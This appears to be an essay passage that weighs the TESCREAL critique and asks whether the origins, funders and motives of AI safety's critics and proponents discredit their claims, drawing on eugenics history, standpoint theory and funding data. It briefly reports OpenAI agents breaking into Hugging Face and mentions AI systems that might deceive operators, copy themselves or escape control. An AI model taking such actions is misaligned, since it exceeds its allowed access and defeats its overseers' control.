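James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a more serious attempt in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a democratic socialist and a transhumanist. Sennesh was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University in 2025, when the two returned to the theme in a podcast episode, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* In the essay, they accuse the critics of imagining that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes a toxic, reactionary bundle of ideas. They say that conspiracy analysis of this kind has a long history and always misleads. They share some of the critics' objections to the philosophies, and more of their objections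 to the elites. But they argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that condemning the philosophies wholesale discourages people from thinking about new technologies just when they need to.

Hughes and Sennesh's charge of conspiracy thinking has much the same form as the argument it opposes. They place the TESCREAL critique in a family with an ugly past and treat that as a reason to distrust it. To do more, they would have to show that Gebru and Torres repeat the conspiracy theorist's mistake of treating acquaintance as coordination. Gebru provided some basis for this when she told the Truthdig audience that one reason for using a single acronym was that people in the bundle "all go to the same conferences". But ideas can spread through conferences without anyone directing them, and most of the ties that she and Torres describe are public. The charge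 better fits some of their followers, such as Dave Troy, who wrote an article that aligned the bundle with Vladimir Putin's agenda. Matthew Adelstein, the student who answered Sacks, devotes much of *Against TESCREALISM*, a 2023 post on his blog Bentham's Bulldog, to Troy's article.

Their point about progressive wings is a stronger objection to the critique. If the same ancestors produced both socialists and libertarians, descent from them doesn't settle anyone's politics. Torres conceded as much to the writer R.U. Sirius, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine (Sirius, 2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*). Torres recognised that left-wing transhumanists exist, but said that Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom, and that the term was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements because those aspects had become the most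 influential.

That is a fair reply about influence, and someone could check it by finding out which authors AI researchers read. But if the label refers to the worst aspects of seven movements, it is no surprise to find bad attitudes throughout whatever it covers.

### Is there one thing to inherit anything?

An argument from lineage works only if a single movement inherited the ideas it traces. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan doubts that the TESCREAL bundle is unified enough to count as one.

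Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label is useful. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree bitterly about AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. "Liberal democracy" describes what the two parties share, and "TESCREAL" can do the same for an outsider puzzled by Silicon Valley. But nobody would infer a senator's views on taxation from a belief in elections, and Brennan complains that Torres makes this kind of inference. Torres, in Brennan's view, treats people who accept one of the seven ideologies as if they accepted them all, though plenty of effective altruists worry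 about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres replied to the general complaint in a list of frequently asked questions, which readers discussed in comments on the forum copy of *The TESCREAL Bungle*. Torres denied claiming that everyone who fits one letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList, and excluded effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals. That exclusion doesn't quite cover the person in Brennan's example, who does care about AI. Elsewhere, Torres requires that a TESCREAList want a posthuman species. This would exclude Brennan's person too, but then the lineage critique would no longer apply to that person's fear of AI.

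Adelstein makes the complaint more rudely, saying that an enemy of democracy could invent an ideology called Demotism, meaning any rule in the name of the people, put fascism and communism in it, and blame democracy for their crimes. The comparison is a little unfair to Gebru and Torres, since fascists and democrats did not share offices and donors. Still, it shows why membership of a set is weak grounds for criticism by itself. A critic has to say which feature the members share and what is wrong with it.

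Brennan also traces Torres's own critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". The evidence is that Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation and has called for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out what this could mean for premature babies and people on ventilators, but allows that Torres may have overstated the case. Torres's remarks to Sirius suggest so, because they support advanced devices that help people who can't walk, provided that giant corporations don't control them. Even if Torres did reject all technological progress, the claim that eugenicists developed transhumanism could still be true.

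Brennan is more persuasive in arguing that the dispute depends on facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever either group thinks about future generations. But Brennan contradicts this at the end of the essay by saying that Torres and the TESCREALists differ "entirely and exclusively" over what utopia should look like. If the earlier passage is right, tracing either side's intellectual ancestry can't settle the argument.

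### Andreessen's chosen ancestors

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, names its own intellectual ancestors in a closing list of about fifty "patron saints". The list includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity. It also includes Nick Land, a philosopher whom neoreactionaries admire, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. Earlier in October 2023, Torres had remarked to Sirius on the historical link between futurism and fascism. Third Bit (2026), a blog, cites Andreessen's manifesto and the TESCREAL paper to argue that technology leaders now tell the story every authoritarian movement tells, in which they alone can lead people to a brighter future.

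Andreessen also argues from genealogy. In his manifesto, he lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a long demoralisation campaign, which he attributes to old ideas, many of them derived from communism. He thus uses against both the safety camp and the ethics camp the kind of argument they usually use against each other. If communist ancestry discredits the fear of extinction, it is hard to see why naming a fascist as a patron saint shouldn't discredit techno-optimism.

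Andreessen chose his ancestors himself, rather than having a critic assign them, so his list is good evidence of whom he admired in 2023. It is weaker evidence of what he took from them, since a reader can enjoy Marinetti on fast cars without wanting a dictatorship. The list is not evidence for or against his belief that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, because that depends on how AI systems will behave, which neither Smith nor Marinetti could have known.

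### Torres's change of mind

Some of Torres's opponents look to biography instead. Brennan calls TESCREALism "a personal issue for Torres", who was once a longtermist philosopher.

Torres has described this history openly. Torres first met transhumanism in the mid-2000s, disliked it, and criticized it in a second published paper. Torres then concluded that the technologies were coming whatever anyone did, and that it was better to join the transhumanists and help steer. In 2016, a journal belonging to Hughes's institute published Torres's paper on the kinds of people who might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe. Torres published an introductory book on existential risk in 2017.

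When Gebru asked how Torres got out, Torres gave three reasons. Reading scholars who were not white men had made the techno-utopian vision look impoverished. Studying population ethics, which deals with the value of creating future people, had shown that the arguments for longtermism were weaker than Torres had hoped. And the history of utopian movements that turned violent suggested that a promise of paradise could be dangerous when combined with a willingness to let the ends justify the means.

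Only the second of these is a direct reason to think longtermism is false. The first explains how Torres came across other views, and the third concerns what longtermists might do. None of them concerns how likely AI is to escape human control, so a safety researcher could accept all three and still worry about AI. Torres was also skeptical about that risk, but told Sirius that the route from language models to AGI was "not my area of expertise". By Torres's own account, then, leaving longtermism was mostly a change of mind about values and politics.

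A convert may know things that outsiders don't. Torres remembers conversations, years before the public took notice, about how to get scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. The same convert may also resent old friends, or need to justify the break by painting them as worse than they were. A reader could check Torres's claims about the movement against documents and the memories of others who were there. If the claims come from inside knowledge, most should turn out to be right, including those that help the other side. If they come from a grievance, the errors should mostly make the movement look worse, and Torres should be slow to correct them.

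The public record contains evidence both for and against the view that a grudge motivates Torres's criticism. Torres criticised transhumanism in print before joining the movement, which counts against attributing the criticism to a later falling-out. The concession about Hughes and the narrower definition of a TESCREAList are corrections that a person pursuing a vendetta would resist. On the other side, Brennan complains that Torres presents ordinary activities, such as fundraising and advising people how to talk to journalists, as sinister.

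Torres's years inside the movement add less to the critique's claims about eugenics than one might expect. Torres told Gebru of having been "a bit oblivious" to discriminatory attitudes in the community, and of noticing how common they were only when the two began work on the project. The evidence for that part of the critique therefore comes from published writings, which an outsider could read just as well. This protects it from the charge of grievance, since anyone can check the quotations, but it also means that readers need not defer to Torres about it.

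Some attacks on Torres have been much more personal. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, a long reply to an anonymous author, Torres calls one such attack defamatory and part of a coordinated campaign of harassment and threats against a leading critic of effective altruism. Brennan condemns the threats Torres has received, but argues that a movement isn't responsible for the few people who send them. If Torres is right about the campaign's purpose, the criticism provoked the harassment, so resentment of the harassment can't explain why the criticism began.

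The safety camp also has converts, and Gebru treats one of them, Bengio, much as Torres's opponents treat Torres. She told the Truthdig audience that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and had suddenly become a doomer. She wondered whether scientists wanted to feel "super important". Some may, but Bengio knows a good deal about neural networks, and what he learned about them is at least as plausible an explanation as vanity. Anyone who gives weight to Torres's inside knowledge should consider doing the same for Bengio's.

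### Gebru, Google and DAIR

Gebru's career raises a different suspicion. She worked as an engineer at Apple and a researcher at Microsoft before she joined Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team. She left in December 2020, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She had set conditions for staying, and Google declined them and ended her employment at once. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) calls this an ouster, and Gebru says she was fired. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Adelstein agrees with Google, as does Solana in *Robots are Racist*, a hostile article on the technology site Pirate Wires.

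Whether she was fired or resigned, Gebru's departure from Google gave her experience that few critics have of how a large company treats research that embarrasses it. It also gave her an obvious reason to be angry with Google. That anger might make a reader more careful with her account of Google's motives, but it is a poor explanation of her view of AI safety, because Google is not an effective-altruist organisation.

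By her account, that hostility began earlier. She says that when someone first described effective altruism to her, more than ten years before the conversation, something about it "rubbed me the wrong way". When OpenAI launched in 2015, promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit, she was so angry that she wrote a letter to herself. The quarrel with Google can't have caused opinions she held five years earlier. Better evidence of bias would be that she approached Torres wanting to write about how eugenic thought influences the AGI movement. She was already looking for the link that the paper describes, although she was surprised at how direct it was.

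Researchers often find what they are looking for because it is there, but without an independent check it is hard to know how far Gebru's expectations affected the selection of evidence. One check would be to ask historians with no stake in AI to interpret the same books and emails, recording the transhumanists who opposed eugenics as carefully as those who favoured it.

She also gives a professional motive. She says the TESCREALists are "preventing me from doing my job" because they have come to dominate the field's funding and attention, and she mentions an interview in which Hinton called her concerns minuscule next to his. This could be the complaint of a rival, or a report from a researcher who watched money move away from problems she could document. If the ethics camp got all the funding it wanted, a rival would lose interest in effective altruism, whereas someone who thought its ideas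 harmful would keep criticising them.

Timnit Gebru launched DAIR on the first anniversary of leaving Google, as a place for research free from the influence of large technology companies. At the launch she said that people had elevated AI "to a superhuman level" and needed to bring it back down to earth. So the institute had a position on talk of superhuman AI before the TESCREAL paper existed. That is no more damning than a safety institute believing at its founding that AI is dangerous. In both cases, the early position gives readers a reason to look harder at the evidence.

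### If descent from eugenicists taints a field

Descent from eugenics is the most serious charge in the TESCREAL paper, and it suits a parity test because the legacy of eugenicists includes much more than transhumanism.

Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also developed correlation and regression, which measure how well one quantity predicts another. In *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, published in Nautilus, the mathematician Aubrey Clayton describes how Galton ranked the races by applying the bell curve to human ability. The usual measure of correlation is named after Karl Pearson, and Ronald Fisher did much to establish statistical significance as a standard for research. Pearson and Fisher both held a chair of eugenics at University College London. Universities and scientific societies have since removed all three men's names from buildings and prizes.

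People who audit AI systems for unfairness use these men's tools constantly. If a face-recognition system misidentifies 12 of 100 dark-skinned women and 3 of 100 light-skinned men, its maker might blame bad luck. Pearson's chi-squared test compares these results with those expected if the system were equally accurate for both groups, which would be 7.5 errors and 92.5 correct answers in each. For each of the four counts, the auditor squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The four results add up to about 5.8. An equally accurate system would produce a total at least that high only about one time in sixty, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. *Gender Shades*, Gebru's own best-known study, written with Joy Buolamwini in 2018, compared the error rates of commercial systems across groups like these.

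If ancestry is enough to taint a field, the following argument should be sound:

1. When eugenicists developed a body of thought partly to serve eugenics, whatever grew out of it deserves distrust.
2. Eugenicists developed much of modern statistics, partly to rank human beings.
3. Fairness audits grew out of modern statistics.
4. So fairness audits deserve distrust.

Nobody seems to have put this argument to Gebru and Torres in print, so it is best taken as an illustration. Adelstein came closest when he asked whether the philosopher John Rawls's support for eugenics discredits every idea that stems from Rawls. He also objects that Torres treats descent as transitive, so that eugenics infects one movement after another "like a virus". He doesn't mention statistics, which is a harder example for Torres to answer than Rawls. Eugenicists built statistical tools that are named after them and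 that auditors still use. The path from Julian Huxley to a present-day safety researcher is longer, and many people along it had no interest in selective breeding.

Some writers would accept the conclusion, at least partly. According to an essay reposted on the blog Ongoing Class Struggle (2022), the tools of statistics "were designed to produce hierarchies of human worth". A review from the Social Science Research Council describes a recent book, *Disabling Intelligences*, that traces eugenics through statistics into AI. This position is consistent, but it would make the ethics camp's work harder if it meant giving up statistical tests, because an auditor without them would struggle to answer a company that blamed its system's errors on chance.

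The biologist Jerry Coyne rejects the first premise. In *The ideologues* (2022), a reply to Clayton on Why Evolution Is True, he argues that nobody should abandon chi-squared tests because of their founders' racism, even if the harsher claims about the founders were true. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, takes a position between Clayton's and Coyne's in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020). Gelman had long thought Fisher's racism the least interesting thing about him. But so many leading figures in the history of statistics shared such attitudes that Gelman looks for a connection. He finds it in the error of mistaking what one can measure for what one wants to know, such as IQ scores for intelligence. An auditor can watch for that error and keep the chi-squared test. A safety researcher could treat the history of transhumanism the same way.

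The Rockefeller Foundation is a second test case, this one about funding. In the 1920s and 1930s it funded eugenics research, including work at a German institute for anthropology, human heredity and eugenics. More recently it gave nearly $200,000 to DAIR and $300,000 to Black in AI, a group that Gebru co-founded, according to its announcement *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). The announcement also mentions that the foundation funded the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Anyone who counts Thiel's money against DeepMind and effective altruism has to explain why Rockefeller's doesn't count against DAIR. Solana ridicules Gebru's account of the history of eugenics and, in the same article, lists Rockefeller among DAIR's backers, but doesn't connect the two.

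It would have been a weak point anyway. The people who funded eugenics in the 1930s had no say in a grant made in 2022, and DAIR was already operating with money from other donors when the grant arrived. To use Adelstein's example, a gift from Thiel plainly wouldn't make everyone at the Red Cross bad, and the Rockefeller grant is at least as innocent. Thiel's money, by contrast, reached DeepMind at its beginning, when it could still shape the company.

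### Ideas still at work

Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that their case doesn't rest on ancestry alone. According to DAIR's web page on their paper, the discriminatory attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and lead to systems that harm marginalised people. Torres cites leading longtermists who have referred approvingly to the work of Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. On this view, the history explains where the attitudes came from, and the objection is that people hold them today.

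Even some effective altruists accept part of the TESCREAL critique. In the comments on Brennan's essay, one participant acknowledged that some prominent people in the movement had held strong eugenic views or very controversial views about race. The commenter also mentioned an early paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic" trends, in which less intelligent people have more children, as a possible existential risk, though not a very important one. Another participant replied that a scholar whose job is to list every possible catastrophe should include the implausible ones. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* describes a wider revival of such ideas in the technology world but doesn't tie it specifically to AI safety.

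This answer defeats the simple parity test. A chi-squared test contains no ranking of races, and an auditor can use one to expose the attitudes Pearson held. If some AGI researchers still rank people as Galton did, they differ from the auditor in a way that matters.

But the answer also changes what the critics have to prove. If the complaint is about current attitudes, the evidence has to come from what people now say and build, and the critics no longer need to trace where the ideas came from. Whether a transhumanist is at fault would depend on whether they hold racist views, regardless of any link to Huxley. The critics must also show how common those views are, which a collection of shocking quotations from a large movement can't do.

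They also need a consistent definition of eugenics. Torres counts transhumanism as a "liberal" form of it, in which individuals rather than governments decide on enhancement. When Sirius asked about altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases, Torres said this could be permissible in some circumstances, but worried that it would lead to enhancement. Many people would draw the line in the same place. But a definition that covers every choice about the genes of future children would make Torres's exception a kind of eugenics too. A narrower definition, limited to coercion or ranking people's worth, would exclude Torres's exception, but it would also exclude the views of many transhumanists.

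Attitudes people hold today could still bear on the fear of catastrophe itself, most plausibly through the idea of intelligence. Galton and the inventors of IQ testing encouraged people to think of intelligence as a single quantity that some have more of than others. Explaining the singularity in Truthdig, Torres described the expected machine as towering over humans as humans tower over cockroaches, which sounds like the same scale extended upwards. If forecasts of superintelligence depend on such a scale, the argument relies on a doubtful idea with eugenic associations, and critics are right to attack it on that point.

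Not every forecast depends on a single scale of intelligence. A researcher doesn't have to assume that one number measures all minds to ask whether an AI system will be able to break into computers, deceive its operators or copy itself. To discredit that researcher's forecast, a critic would have to find a step in it that fails without that assumption.

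## The case that the critics' origins differ in ways that matter

A critic of AI safety can admit to having funders, intellectual ancestors and a career to protect, and still reject the parity argument, because having such origins makes the two sides only very weakly alike. A chest doctor and a cigarette company both earn money from what they tell people about smoking, but few patients decide that they must trust both or neither. Critics of AI safety point to differences in who suffers the harm, who has the power to shape a field, who is open about where they stand, and whose claims other people can check. Some add that they were never trying to debunk a belief.

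### Seeing a harm from underneath

The idea that people who suffer under an arrangement may understand it better has Marxist roots. In *Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1920) argued that the owners of industry could understand the economy only until that understanding threatened their rule. They could not accept a sound theory of economic crises, for example, because that would mean seeing society as another class did. As a minority ruling in its own interest, they had to keep everyone else confused, and they had to deceive themselves as well to rule with a good conscience. Workers didn't need these illusions, because they could free themselves only by ending class society and so gained from seeing how it worked.

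In *The Standpoint of the Proletariat*, Lukács held that the bourgeoisie and the proletariat face the same facts but understand them through different concepts. In an example he took from Marx, an economist who considers a machine by itself concludes that any conflict over machines is an illusion, because the machine lightens work and shortens the hours needed. Marx considered the machine in a capitalist's factory, where it lengthened the working day and made the work more intense.

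Lukács did not think that workers saw all this automatically. He used "class consciousness" to mean what they would think if they fully grasped their situation, which could differ greatly from what most of them actually thought. They had to reach it through deliberate action and self-criticism. But somebody has to say what the workers would think, and in practice it was a theorist such as Lukács, a banker's son. The sociologist Karl Mannheim would answer that the workers' outlook depended on their social position as much as anyone's did.

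Beginning in the 1970s, feminist philosophers developed the idea into standpoint theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists the theory's main claims: knowledge is socially situated, marginalised people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and research, especially on power, should start from their lives.

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explained why ordinary scientific method isn't enough. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results will reveal a bias that only one team has, but not one that every team shares. Researchers therefore need to start from the lives of people outside their own circle. In her example, from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did the cooking, cleaning and care that freed men for abstract work, and the better they did it, the less it looked to those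 men like work. A sociologist who starts from the women's lives will ask why mostly women do this work and how the economy and the state benefit from it.

Harding called her standard "strong objectivity" because it requires researchers to examine their own social position as critically as they examine their subject. Her later work *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* contrasts it with the "weak objectivity" of science that claims to be free of values.

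On her account, the questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may have to come from elsewhere. The origin of *Gender Shades* illustrates this. Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, began investigating face analysis after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Her experience led her to a question that the makers of such software had neglected. *Gender Shades* answered it by measuring error rates, which would be the same if a white man had measured them.

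For the same reason, standpoint theorists say that a standpoint has to be achieved. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, nor Marx a factory worker, though both reasoned from those positions. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, concludes that men can achieve feminist standpoints, and white people Black feminist ones. Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, warned against romanticising the view from below, which is hard to learn and can be mistaken like any other. She still preferred it, because people who have been harmed by a supposedly impartial view are less likely to believe in the "god trick", her name for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere.

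Requiring that a standpoint be achieved protects the theory from the charge that it gives people authority because of their identity, but it brings back the difficulty with Lukács. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has complained that achieving a standpoint can come to mean agreeing with people who have doctorates in the humanities.

Haraway and Harding both accept the parity argument's starting point, that everybody's thinking has social causes, but they deny that this makes all positions equal. Haraway calls relativism another god trick, because the relativist claims to stand everywhere equally and so answers for no position in particular. Harding adds that relativism is sometimes the most that dominant groups can bear to concede to their critics. Someone who shares her view might hear "you have origins too" as the more powerful side's offer to treat both positions as equal.

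### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro's study of conference papers applies this kind of argument to AI safety. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's idea that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he were humanity in general. They argue that AI safety repeats this mistake when it calls loss of control over machines a "catastrophe" and harm to Black people "bias".

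They derived three expectations from Wynter and said in advance what would count against each, and all three held. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but research on racial harm did not spread with them. More than half of it appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers. Almost 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and fewer than 1% on systems in actual use, whereas 19% of the papers that named Black communities drew on systems in use and 21% on human participants. Marx similarly criticized economists for considering machines apart from the factory.

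The most telling evidence concerns harm that safety measures cause. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These papers presented their findings as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro coded this vocabulary separately from their sorting of papers into safety and ethics, so the sorting doesn't explain the gap. If Harding is right, we should expect this sort of gap when few people in a field are affected by its work.

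Researchers who seldom publish on racism or on catastrophe at these conferences may simply be studying what is easiest to measure on a computer. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, their dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though the sample leaves out preprints and company reports and so misses a good deal of work on those dangers. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake, but their counts alone can't establish that.

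The ethics camp doesn't do very well by this standard either. Only 77 of its 4,226 papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, and about one in ten used data from participants. Silva and Oduro say that AI ethics has faults, and they cite earlier critics who also used Wynter to attack the field's roots in Western philosophy.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a more general worry about who gets to speak for the people harmed. Táíwò (2020), in *Being-in-the-Room*, found the core claims of standpoint theory "entirely unobjectionable" and blamed the problem on habits of deference. His essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* opens with a journalist who offers him a story because she doesn't know what it is like to be Black. The people worst affected by injustice are rarely available for such offers. According to *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), Cooper Union's announcement of an event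 on his argument, they are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or among the 44% of people without internet access. A professor who belongs to a harmed group may have been spared the harm, and deferring to the professor can leave the rest of the group unheard.

Extinction would leave no survivors whose lives could provide a starting point. Bristow and colleagues report the linguist Emily Bender's argument that elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to be harmed by AI unless everyone is. That may explain why rich people pay attention to it. But if exposure to a harm helps people notice it, the rich deserve some credit for noticing this one. Engineers who watch new models misbehave before anyone outside the company can see it are also in a useful position, though hardly a marginal one. Standpoint theory gives critics a good claim to be heard on what AI safety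 leaves out, but much less reason to call its forecasts wrong.

### The power to shape a field

A foundation with billions of dollars and an institute with a few million may both have interests, but only the foundation has enough money to create a profession. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that effective altruism and longtermism get outsized resources and convert them into influence. They cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. The majority leader later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the donor had access, but it doesn't show that Heinrich did anything he wouldn't have done without Katz.

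Silva and Oduro describe a subtler influence. AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers for which they will stop or add safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. People build tests for the listed dangers, and researchers work on problems that have tests and grants. A few companies can therefore decide much of what a field studies without telling any researcher what to conclude.

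This kind of power should affect how much an outsider learns from agreement among experts. Suppose a researcher who examines a harmless AI system wrongly reports danger one time in five. Three researchers who err independently will all wrongly report danger only once in 125 times (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5), so a warning from all three is strong evidence. If one donor picked all three because they shared its outlook, they may err on the same systems, and then all three could be wrong as often as one time in five. A small institute can be as biased as the donor, but it can't bias a hundred other researchers in the same direction.

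That difference is real, and it is the best reason to worry more about a large funder's influence than a small one's. But we can't infer from it whether the consensus is wrong, or in which direction. A reader who suspects that the donor has inflated the apparent agreement can look for people who reached the same conclusion without its help.

The safety camp can use the same reasoning against industry optimists. Chip makers, investors and AI companies can also get many people to repeat the same view. By 2026 the optimists had the White House's support, so Sacks could not claim to be a minor critic facing a large, organized opponent.

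How far safety money has crowded out ethics is also less clear than the complaint suggests. Bristow and colleagues note that some in the safety camp deny any imbalance of resources. In Silva and Oduro's own sample, ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by almost two to one over the six years, and safety moved ahead only in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at 5% to 7% of all accepted papers, although their share at the general machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%. Conference papers are a poor measure of influence in Washington, so the complaint about policy could still be right.

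### Declared and hidden positions

Haraway thought people should say where they are speaking from. She called a claim irresponsible if nobody can locate the person making it and hold them to account. Many critics of AI safety meet her standard. AlgorithmWatch says it starts from rights and democratic participation. Silva and Oduro name the fellowship that supported their study and disclose that they used Anthropic's model Claude to help structure and edit it. If AI safety's funders hide their position, the critics seem to deserve more trust.

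Loi and colleagues think that longtermists hide moral commitments behind arithmetic. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so multiplying its probability by the number of lives at stake looks neutral, but this method favours whatever can be counted. Trillions of future lives are easy to include, while a violation of someone's dignity has no obvious number and is left out. Choosing the method therefore already means siding with utilitarians against defenders of rights, though a reader can come away thinking that the mathematics settled the dispute.

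This is a fair criticism of some presentations of longtermism, but it is hard to call the commitment hidden. Longtermists have written whole books defending it, and Loi and colleagues found the premise they reject in its defenders' published work.

The safety camp often compares well with its critics on funding. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants, which makes them much easier to map. Anyone who distrusts concealment should be more suspicious of the unlabelled posts that Dowdell traced than of a published grant to Redwood Research.

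Optimists have their own version of the argument, that a commercial motive is at least visible. Everybody knows that Nvidia sells chips and can allow for that when its executives talk about export controls. A philanthropist who says he only wants to save humanity gives listeners no such warning. This argument has some merit, although an unlabelled post by a paid influencer hides a commercial motive too. Listeners can also infer from a visible motive only which way a speaker may lean, not how far or whether the speaker is right.

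Some people also have decent reasons for withholding information. Bristow and colleagues left out some of their references to protect individuals and keep attention off single incidents, and they did not name the people who commented on their drafts. This makes their account harder to check, but it is only weak evidence of bad faith. Openness matters mainly because it helps others check claims, and some claims are much easier to check than others.

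### Harms on record and forecasts

Loi and colleagues point out that a long series of coin flips can support an estimate of the chance of heads, but no such series exists for the chance of human-level AI by 2030. They say that a survey of experts on that question collects "personal judgments, not objective data". AlgorithmWatch prefers to work on harms that it can document. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, for instance, it looked at how language models handled political questions and found that their safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. A reader who distrusted AlgorithmWatch could have put similar questions to the same models.

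This may be the strongest of the proposed differences, because it explains why origins would matter more on one side. The author's dishonesty mattered to Nysha only because the book was her one source on Namibian butterflies. People who can check a harm for themselves are not in her position, but those who have to rely on a forecaster's judgment are closer to it and have good reason to ask what shaped that judgment.

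The stakes make this dependence worse. If ten trillion people could live in the future, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives on average. If the forecaster's estimate was a thousand times too high, the figure falls to ten thousand. Nobody has a record of past extinctions to show which estimate is better, so a bias the forecaster never noticed can decide whether the policy looks better than building hospitals.

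The safety camp can answer part of this by counting only people now alive. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion means 80 million expected deaths, and most governments would spend heavily to prevent that. The 1% is still a judgment, but the conclusion no longer depends on multiplying it by an enormous and equally uncertain number of future people.

More importantly, people can already check parts of the forecasts of catastrophe. Investigators can examine how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without trusting a longtermist, and the break-in is a documented harm in AlgorithmWatch's sense. Inferring the end of humanity from a break-in still takes judgment, and the forecaster's background deserves the most attention at that step.

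Critics make forecasts as well. Bristow and colleagues find that many in the ethics camp consider uncontrollable AI a negligible risk for the foreseeable future. That is also a probability estimate, and no series of trials supports it. Loi and colleagues propose that human-rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against threats to survival. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, which is a personal judgment of the kind they object to. They concede that the related charge, that longtermists neglect such paths, would need empirical research. The same standard applies to a skeptic who says that AI will stay harmless or an investor who says that it will make everyone rich.

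Loi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that forecasters treat superintelligence as inevitable. That description fits Sam Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. They also cite Yudkowsky's essay calling for AI development to be shut down as a gloomier example of such determinism, but someone who demands a shutdown must think that one is possible.

### Attacking an agenda

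Many critics would say that none of this affects their main complaint, which is about what AI safety does with its money and influence. Someone can share that complaint while believing every warning about AI. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they reject the "intellectual apparatus" that longtermists have built around that claim. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point using a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. They separate the general concept of AI safety, which is keeping AI from doing serious harm, from one particular conception of it, which has its own view of AGI's place in history. Gebru and Torres could be right about that conception without casting doubt on the general goal of preventing serious harm.

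The reply that a critique would also undermine the critic's own beliefs works only if the critique tries to undermine a belief. It doesn't apply to the complaint that a few companies and foundations are deciding, without any vote, which AI dangers society will prepare for. Even if the danger of extinction is real and the donors are perfectly sincere, that complaint is just as strong, and perhaps stronger, because more depends on the decision.

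A different parity argument can still apply. Anyone who thinks private donors shouldn't set priorities for the public has to say the same about the ten foundations behind Humanity AI. But this is a test of consistency in applying a political principle, and a critic can pass it by objecting to both groups of donors.

This case is harder to make when critics object that safety gets too much attention, rather than that the wrong people are deciding. Whether it gets too much depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's funding for safety research at $336 million, which would be too much if the risk were one in a billion and too little if it were one in ten. When they contrast "concrete harms today" with "imagined catastrophes tomorrow", they have already assumed that the risk is small. This kind of attack on the agenda therefore relies on a belief about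 AI, and critics need evidence for that belief.

Silva and Oduro can partly escape the debunking argument because they dispute what should count as a catastrophe. They quote Max Tegmark's remark that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter", and reply that anti-Blackness has already been catastrophic, through slavery and colonialism. This claim is about values and history and doesn't depend on a forecast. It can justify caring more about racial harm than AI safety researchers do, but not caring less about extinction, which would kill Black people along with everyone else.

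The safety camp can claim the same exemption. When its members say that OpenAI or Anthropic shouldn't gamble with everyone's future on its own authority, they are criticizing a concentration of power, and pointing to Tallinn's donations doesn't answer that criticism.

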